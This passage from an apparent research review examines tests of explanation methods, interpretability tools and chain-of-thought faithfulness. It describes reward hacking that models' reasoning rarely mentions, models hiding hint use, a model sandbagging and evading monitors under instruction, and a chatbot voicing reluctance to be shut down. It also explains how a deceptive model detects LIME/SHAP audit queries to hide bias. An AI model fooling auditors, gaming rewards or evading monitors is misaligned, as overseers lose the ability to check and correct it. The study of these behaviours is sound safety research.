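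They therefore designed tasks in which the right map would look different. In one, each image had a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, as the plain gradient did, and its maps for the trained networks differed from those for a random network.

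This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the model to some extent. But Yona and Greenfeld mostly relied on looking at example maps, which the 2018 paper had warned against. Even with their result, someone with ordinary photographs still cannot use guided backpropagation to tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld draw a different lesson, that the test may be too easy to pass to help people choose between methods.

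Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two more problems with the randomisation test. When a network is randomised from the top, the lower layers still work, and features that were strongly active there will probably still have a large effect on the output. A faithful map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original. They also showed that maps of meaningless noise can get excellent scores, because noise never resembles the original map. The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use it for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation.

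### Removing the important pixels

Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the classifier gets worse. But a classifier may fail on an image full of grey holes only because it has never seen one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an existing network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged images reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there.

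They therefore retrained a network from scratch after every deletion, a procedure known as remove-and-retrain. If a method had found the pixels that matter, the new network should do badly. They compared each method with a random choice of pixels and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the model. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks on two of their three image datasets, after they removed the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

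| How the pixels were ranked | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, while VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still.

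Part of this failure comes from how the pixels were ranked. A pixel with a large negative score strongly influences the output, but a ranking from highest to lowest puts it at the bottom and so keeps it in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the three basic methods did slightly better than random, though still much worse than VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why those two did so well, but they noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

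This could be an advantage in the test without being a sign of faithfulness, since a network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't guess a whole missing bird. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that on small photographs Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; later version presented at a 2026 workshop) also reports that the test favours blurry maps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves give the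 retrained network a clue, for example when they form the shape of a bird.

A more basic difficulty is that the retrained network is not the one the map describes. Suppose a network diagnoses arthritis from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and a map correctly highlights the tag. A new network trained without the tag can learn to diagnose arthritis from the bones and may do just as well. The map would then score poorly on the test, even though it was faithful. Remove-and-retrain measures whether the highlighted pixels contain information that is missing from the rest of the image, and the original model only sometimes relies on such information.

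### Hiding a biased model

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the explanation's reader. Slack and colleagues asked how a company could get a biased model past a regulator who used LIME or SHAP.

LIME and SHAP both learn about a model by feeding it altered copies of real cases. These copies are often unrealistic, and one might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of criminal history. Slack and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise such copies, then used it to send them to a harmless model and send cases that looked real to a biased one. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly described the harmless model, even though the biased model made the decisions about real people.

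They tried this on ProPublica's court data, on crime statistics for American communities, and on German loan applications. The biased model used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. In the simplest version of the attack, the harmless model used a single unrelated feature. LIME ranked that feature as most important for every test case in the court and crime data, and for 91% of the loan applications. The attack succeeded against SHAP for 84% of the court cases, all of the crime data and 85% of the loans.

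SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless model used two features. In that case, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of the court cases and 71% of the crime data. SHAP's scores have to add up to a fixed total, so when no single feature stands out, SHAP tends to spread them over several features, which can include race. In the attack on SHAP, the combined model also sometimes misclassified real cases as altered copies, so its predictions matched the biased model's on 91% of the court cases but only 75% of the crime data.

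These models still discriminated by race in decisions about real people, so an auditor could have caught them by comparing those decisions across races. Alignment researchers may have no such check, and a model that can detect when someone is testing it could hide its behaviour in the same way without a company's help. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), which targets this attack.

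### Looking for a false cue

Most model failures are unintended. For instance, a network that detects hip fractures may rely on the type of scanner because some hospitals that treat more fractures also use a particular scanner. A developer would want an explanation method to reveal this reliance before anyone suspected the scanner.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting false cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the X-rays of all the youngest children, so that a network could identify this group from the tag. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to other images and counted how often the network's answer changed to the group that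 went with it. They used only networks whose answers changed this way more than 85% of the time, and compared them with normal networks whose answers did so less than 10% of the time.

When the tag was present, all four attribution methods tested tended to highlight it. Each map received a score for its similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. On the hand X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.65 and guided backpropagation 0.81. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks that ignored it, with scores of 0.56 and 0.61. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network was using it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods.

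The researchers then compared maps from the two kinds of network using only X-rays without the tag, to imitate a developer who does not know about it. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.37 for the gradient, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. Although the gradient maps differed, a developer usually has no normal network to compare with, and a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot point to the tag.

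They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on a false cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned about possible false cues. So the maps made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and who used TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output.

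*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure to dispute the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. The user study is harder to rebut this way, because a statistic may detect a difference that a person looking at maps would miss.

### Reading attention weights

Some researchers hoped to avoid separate explanation methods by reading numbers the model already computes. Many language models use attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the next step of the calculation. If a model classifies a film review as negative and puts most of the attention weight on "dreadful", the weights seem to explain the classification.

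Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. They found that the weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word. They could also often substitute very different weights without changing the prediction much. If attention to "dreadful" and attention to "the" lead to the same prediction, it is hard to say that either explains it.

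Wiegreffe and Pinter answered later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text instead of training a model to produce them, which does not show that a model could have learned such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights. A simpler model that had to rely on these weights did worse than one that used the original weights, so the original weights had captured something about which words mattered. On some tasks, though, a model that gave every word equal attention did about as well as one that learned its weights, so attention could explain little about the predictions.

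Both sides had a point because they wanted different things from an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted the one account of why the model gave its answer, which attention weights do not provide. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that several accounts might be reasonable, and attention weights can help provide one if someone first checks that the model depends on them. In either case, a high weight on a word is a reason to test whether removing the word changes the model's answer.

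### What complete scores leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, that some of the problems found in the experiments are unavoidable for any method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Improving such a method cannot remove these problems while it keeps both properties. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

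The income example shows why this causes trouble. The function in that example rises to 1 and then stays flat, and integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 at x = 2. A model that rises steadily, with f(x) = x/2, gets the same score because it also goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. So does a model that rises to 1.5 at x = 1.5 and falls back to 1 at x = 2. For an applicant with an income of 2, earning slightly more would make no difference under the first model, help under the second and hurt under the third. The applicant can't tell which is true from the score, since it is 1 in all three cases.

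Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this can happen at any input. Suppose someone wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and answers by looking only at the scores. Let p be their chance of being right in the worst case where the true answer is "raise", and q their chance in the worst case where it is "lower". Under the theorem,

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. It assumes that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can represent, and that the baseline includes values away from the input.

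The gradient correctly measures the effect of a small change in income, although it had seemed to fail in this example. At x = 2 it is 0, and a slightly higher income would make no difference. Integrated gradients instead compares the applicant with someone who has no income. Each method is correct for the comparison it makes, but people make mistakes when they use one to answer a question that requires the other.

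The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the real effect with the effect inferred from the methods' scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, and few people would use an explanation method to learn about one pixel.

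Someone who can run a model can often test whether it responds to a feature by changing that feature and looking at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether it responds to a watermark of ten pixels. The check never gives a false positive and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time. Because the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of features, this method is practical for testing a specific suspicion but not for searching through everything the model might be using.

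*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally accurate models can rely on different features. If income and savings rise together, one training run may produce a model that mainly uses income and the next a model that mainly uses savings, so a faithful ranking has to change between them. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know which feature matters in the world, but much less of one for an auditor who wants to know what a single model does.

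### Which uses survive

The next table compares the main results for image and tabular models. A dash means that no test described above covered the method.

| Method | Weights or labels randomised | Top-ranked pixels removed | Visible tag | Effect of a small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Worse than random | Highlighted, with false alarms | Sometimes better than guessing |
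| SmoothGrad | Map changes | Worse than random, but very good if squared | Highlighted, with false alarms | Sometimes better than guessing |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Worse than random | Highlighted, with false alarms | Close to guessing |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Worse than random | Highlighted most strongly, with most false alarms | – |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Good, perhaps because its maps are smooth | – | – |
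| LIME | – | – | – | Sometimes better than guessing |
| SHAP | – | Poor for one version | – | Close to guessing |

No method did well on every test, and some did well on one but badly on another. Guided backpropagation was the worst at distinguishing trained networks from random ones and the best at highlighting a planted tag. Both results make sense if it mostly highlights sharp edges, which a printed tag has. Hendrycks and his co-author criticise saliency maps harshly. Their criticism fits guided backpropagation well but is unfair to the plain gradient, which is exact for very small changes and passed the randomisation test.

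Attribution is still useful when a developer suspects that a model relies on a particular visible cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on inputs that contain the cue, for the label it is supposed to favour. Since the map may highlight the cue even if the model doesn't rely on it, the developer should then add the cue to other inputs and see whether the model's answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to select their networks. For a linear model, most of the methods describe each feature's effect correctly, but people need an explanation less because they can read the coefficients.

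Alignment researchers mostly need to find problems that nobody has thought of, in models that may behave differently when tested, and explanation methods did worst under these conditions. The maps themselves therefore justify only a small transfer weight for this part of explainable AI. The tests of these methods justify a larger one, because anyone who proposes a new way to look inside a model can use them too, by randomising the model's weights, planting a cue with a known effect or building a model designed to deceive. Later researchers reused some of these checks on language models. The negative results also count where they spared alignment researchers the same attempts.

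Much of this value probably comes from the few papers that tested many methods, rather than from the larger number that proposed new ones. The testing is unfinished, and the 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* treats the lack of sound benchmarks for attribution as an open problem, eight years after the first of these tests appeared.

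## What later interpretability research took from explainable AI

Poor results for saliency maps helped to start a new branch of interpretability research. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began to describe his approach as "mechanistic", and mechanistic interpretability now refers to research that tries to identify the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that he coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which researchers increasingly distrusted after tests such as Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Many of the people who took up the new approach came from AI safety, so those tests probably spared them some work on saliency maps. But they also drew on explainable AI more than the new name suggests.

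### Attribution inside the network

Activation patching replaces an internal value of a network with its value from another input, to see what effect that value has. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a standard technique and credit a 2020 paper that used it to study gender bias.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains activation patching with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the small language model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the model outputs "John" instead. To find where the model represents who is giving the bag, researchers run it on the changed sentence, replace a single internal value with the one from the original sentence, and let the later layers continue from there. If the output changes back to "Mary", that value carried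 the information.

Write M for how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", a for the original value and a′ for its replacement. The effect of the patch is

M(a′) − M(a).

This measurement is exact, but every patch requires a separate run of the model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Testing each head at each position in a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 120,000 runs.

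Nanda's faster method, attribution patching, assumes that the change is small enough for M to behave like a straight line near a. The first-order Taylor approximation is then

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

The method multiplies the change in each internal number by that number's gradient and adds up the results. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the GPT-2 XL example, this is about 30,000 times faster.

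Explainable AI already had this formula in gradient-times-input, a feature attribution method that scores each feature by multiplying its difference from a baseline by the gradient. Attribution patching applies the same rule to values inside the network, with the second sentence as the baseline. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) describe the version for connections between components as "essentially identical" to gradient-times-input.

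That does not prove that alignment researchers needed the older rule. *AtP* (2024), a paper on improving attribution patching, credits the approximation to Nanda and to two papers from 2016 and 2017 on reducing the computation networks need. A first-order approximation is basic calculus, and someone who wanted a faster version of activation patching could have derived it quickly. Learning where such an approximation fails and how to repair it takes much longer, and explainable AI researchers had spent years on that.

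### Repairs from older methods

The approximation ignores curvature. The next term in the expansion is

½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Doubling the change in a doubles the estimate but quadruples this term. Nanda accordingly found that attribution patching worked fairly well for small values, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for large ones, such as the running total to which every layer adds its output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak correlation between the estimates and the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. As the title says, the method was still better than a slower automated search at finding the parts of a model that matter for a task.

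Attribution patching can also miss a real effect. In the income example from the previous section, patching income from 2 to 0 lowers the credit score by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Integrated gradients had already solved this problem for inputs, and Hanna and colleagues applied the same solution inside the network. They blend the two input texts in several proportions (five were enough), compute the gradient for each blend, and use the average gradient in place of ∇M(a).

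They tested this on six simple language tasks with GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections between its components. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour when every other connection carries values from the contrasting input. In one task, the model had to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Plain attribution patching produced useless circuits for this task until they had 1,000 connections, because it missed an essential connection near the input that the version with integrated gradients found. Across the six tasks, the integrated gradients version's circuits were at least as faithful as the plain method's.

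Exact patching still did better in some cases. On the John-and-Mary task, the circuits it found soon recovered more than 80% of the model's preference for the right name, while those found with either approximation levelled off at about 60%.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repairs attribution patching in a different way, borrowing from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from 2015. That method starts from a model's output score and passes it backward, dividing it among the components of each layer so that the total stays the same. Its rules treat some parts of the calculation, including the attention weights, as constants, which makes each layer behave as if it were linear. *RelP* keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficient that these rules produce.

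They compared both versions with exact patching on 100 pairs of sentences like Nanda's. In the GPT-2 Large layers that process each word separately, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for the new version. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. In a separate test on a small model, the new version found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. However, researchers have to choose suitable rules for each type of model, and the experiments covered only small and medium-sized models on tasks with one-word answers.

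*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects attribution patching's estimate with the second-order term. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the error on GPT-2, so researchers could measure those four exactly and estimate the rest.

### Directions that stand for concepts

TCAV, the method that did best in the study of dog classifiers, comes from a 2018 paper by Been Kim and colleagues, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test for stripes, a user supplies photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. TCAV records a layer's internal values for each photograph and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction v, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, stands for stripes. Kim and colleagues called it a concept activation vector.

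To see whether a model uses stripes to recognise zebras, TCAV takes photographs of zebras and computes

v · ∇M(h)

for each one, where h is the layer's internal values and M is now the model's score for "zebra". A positive result means that a little more of the stripe direction would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive result. Any two sets of photographs will produce some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and rejected concepts whose scores could have arisen by chance.

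The first half of this method is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal values. Language researchers had been training probes since about 2016, for example to predict a word's grammatical role. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. The gradient in TCAV addresses whether the model uses it, though only for small changes in the internal values.

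Steering turns the same idea into a way of controlling a model. One adds a multiple of v to the internal values and lets the model continue. For a small multiple α,

M(h + αv) − M(h) ≈ α v · ∇M(h).

The right-hand side is α times the quantity TCAV computes, so TCAV predicts the effect of steering when α is very small. Attribution patching uses the same formula with a′ − a in place of αv. People who steer language models usually use a much larger α, so they have to run the model to find the effect.

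TCAV probably influenced steering vectors less than their shared mathematics suggests. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to research on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In 2013 researchers showed that subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the embedding for "queen". Alignment researchers could have developed steering from that work without TCAV. There is a stronger case that probes came from explainable AI, because alignment researchers still use them in nearly their original form to look for signs of deception or harmful intent.

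### Tracing behaviour to training examples

An explanation can also point to the training data. If a chatbot says it does not want people to switch it off, for example, someone might want to know whether it is repeating a phrase from a novel or has learned something more general.

In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted a tool from 1970s statistics to this kind of question, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The obvious way to measure an example's influence is to remove it and retrain the model, but that is far too expensive to do for every example. Koh and Liang instead asked what would happen if one example z counted slightly more in training. Let θ be the model's parameters, L the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) and ε the extra weight on z. Training then minimises

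(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where H now holds the second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the example's influence on that case:

−∇L(test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/n. If a "model" only estimates the average of 100 numbers, and that average is 10, the formula predicts that removing a 20 will lower the estimate by 0.1. The true change is 0.101. Like attribution patching, the formula replaces an experiment that takes a lot of computation with a linear estimate.

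The method is harder to apply to neural networks. H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so it is too big to write out for a large model, and training rarely ends at an exact minimum. Koh and Liang avoided writing out H by computing only its products with particular vectors. In later tests, the estimates for deep networks often did not match the results of retraining.

Roger Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They approximated H layer by layer. They also estimated how the finished model would respond to a small nudge towards an example while its other behaviour stayed much the same, instead of the result of retraining from scratch, which is harder to estimate.

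For a chatbot's reply about not wanting to be shut down, the most influential training passages for a small model tended to share phrases with the reply, while those for the largest model were more often related in meaning, including stories about machines that want to survive. Passages in one language also had more influence on text in another in larger models. But a passage's influence nearly vanished when the order of key phrases was reversed, so a sentence that named a person before their office did little to help the model name the person when given the office.

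This is the clearest case of transfer among the methods. Grosse and colleagues used the earlier formula, by name, on a question that matters to alignment. But they had to do a great deal of work to make it usable, and much of the original tool came from statisticians, so explainable AI deserves only part of the credit for the 2023 results.

### Random baselines for probes and autoencoders

Later interpretability research borrowed tests from explainable AI more directly than it borrowed methods. A powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always belong to group 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model cannot have learned the labels, so any success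 comes from the probe. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. A probe that scores 97% on grammar and 92% on arbitrary labels is weaker evidence about the model than one that scores 95% and 70%. They found that popular probes for ELMo, a language model of the time, were not very selective.

Sparse autoencoders raised a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal values as a few active features from a large dictionary. It approximates the internal values x as

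x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ,

where each dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary and most of the zⱼ are zero. A common training objective penalises both the error in this reconstruction and the total size of the zⱼ. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, and they often ask a language model to describe the feature, then check how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the randomisation test to this procedure, citing Adebayo and colleagues as its source. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The scores differed more for small models,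 which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that the scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

An objection similar to Yona and Greenfeld's applies here. Text already has structure that a random network can preserve, and an autoencoder may be describing that structure correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They measured how many different tokens activated each feature, and found that features in later layers depended less on single tokens in trained models but stayed simple in random ones.

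In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. The table shows their main comparison, and higher values are better.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of internal values | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
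| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the three random baselines was not fully random, because it let each direction move during training until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. Training could therefore determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length, and this baseline matched or nearly matched the trained versions on the first two measures. So part of the result may show only that autoencoders need to learn less than people expected.

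Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, to check how many the autoencoders recovered. When all features were equally common, one design found 99.9% of them. Another found only 3, although it reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best design found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%.

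### Comparisons with simple methods

A tool can fail such tests and still be useful. In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders, on practical tasks, with methods that need less compute. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used autoencoders to try to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team reduced its basic research on autoencoders.

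Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at spotting false cues and poor-quality data, tasks for which autoencoders had seemed promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted autoencoders to win, but that the early gains repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. *AxBench* (2025) reached a similar result for steering, where simple methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt, did better than autoencoders.

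*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly rebuts these findings. By choosing and labelling the autoencoder's features better, Jørgensen and Hansen came close on the same benchmark to LoRA, a form of additional training that takes relatively little compute. However, their procedure uses labelled examples, and autoencoders were attractive partly because they might find concepts nobody had thought to label. The 2025 comparisons mostly concerned concepts people could already name, so they provide little evidence about whether autoencoders can find unexpected ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also leave open the possibility that autoencoders may help with other tasks.

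Linear probes performed best in several of these comparisons, which matters when judging how much interpretability research took from explainable AI. When Google DeepMind's team needed a detector for harmful requests, this technique from the older literature worked better than the newer field's best-known tool. The research on probes probably deserves more credit than its simple mathematics suggests, because people had already learned how to train them and what could go wrong.

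### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour. Like a saliency map, a chain of thought can look like an explanation without describing what produced the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with an experiment much like planting a hospital tag in an X-ray. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. They also trained models in settings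 where a flaw in the scoring made cheating easy. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A monitor can work with an incomplete explanation as long as the reasoning reveals serious misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability. A model may not mention a hint on an easy question, yet have to write down its plan for a long and difficult task. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, as Gizmodo noted when GPT-6 Astra came out the following year.

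OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The technology site The Stack quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

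These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do but not that it hides its reasoning in normal use. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts were worried about the model's design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra itself than about a precedent that could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

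The study of models' written reasoning mainly took from explainable AI the idea of faithfulness and the practice of testing it by changing the input. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. If that is right, new research on looking inside models becomes more valuable, but the value of past explainable AI research stays the same.

### Whether the newer field started afresh

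Saphra and Wiegreffe think much of this history is repetition. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated, but when its followers moved to language models around 2021, other researchers were already studying neurons, attention and internal representations there. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented methods and rediscovered findings, then repeated old debates about whether correlations are enough. They point out that popular guides to the newer field tend to begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

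By 2019, language researchers knew that a probe could sometimes extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Autoencoder researchers were still learning a similar lesson in 2025. Attribution patching also had a precedent. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) noted that researchers had already applied gradient attribution to internal neurons, and that such explanations are only as good as the linear approximation behind them. They called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and asked for more benchmarks and practical tests.

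Not all of the newer field's work was reinvention. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit it with explaining how pairs of attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, which went beyond earlier studies of single heads. They also say that its claims about attention more often have causal evidence. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the newer field's defence that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

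Earlier work saved alignment researchers effort only if they knew about it, so the transfer weight should be lower for methods they reinvented and higher for those they cited and used, such as integrated gradients, influence functions and the randomisation test. The latter cases involve at most a few dozen papers out of thousands, although each may have saved a good deal of effort.

Some of the older work on explainable AI may still save interpretability researchers effort. Relevance propagation had existed for ten years before Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to repair attribution patching, which took someone who knew both the explainable AI and interpretability literatures. Rezaei Jafari works in a machine learning group in Berlin and did the first experiments during MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Nanda is one of the paper's co-authors.

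## A decade of adversarial robustness research on images

Robustness research has a simple way to measure progress, which explainable AI lacks. Researchers attack a model and count how often it still gives the right answer. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken more than 30 published defences, likes to show a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After he changes the pixels slightly, people still see the same cat, but the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

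### Why small changes are enough

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks, has 3,072 numbers per image, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "cat" as a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights wᵢ. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε can lower every number with a positive weight and raise every number with a negative one. The score then falls by

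ε Σ |wᵢ|.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the attacker's change moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, 55 being roughly the square root of the 3,072 values in the image. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the ratio is about 388. So a change that is tiny in every pixel can have a large total effect, especially in larger images.

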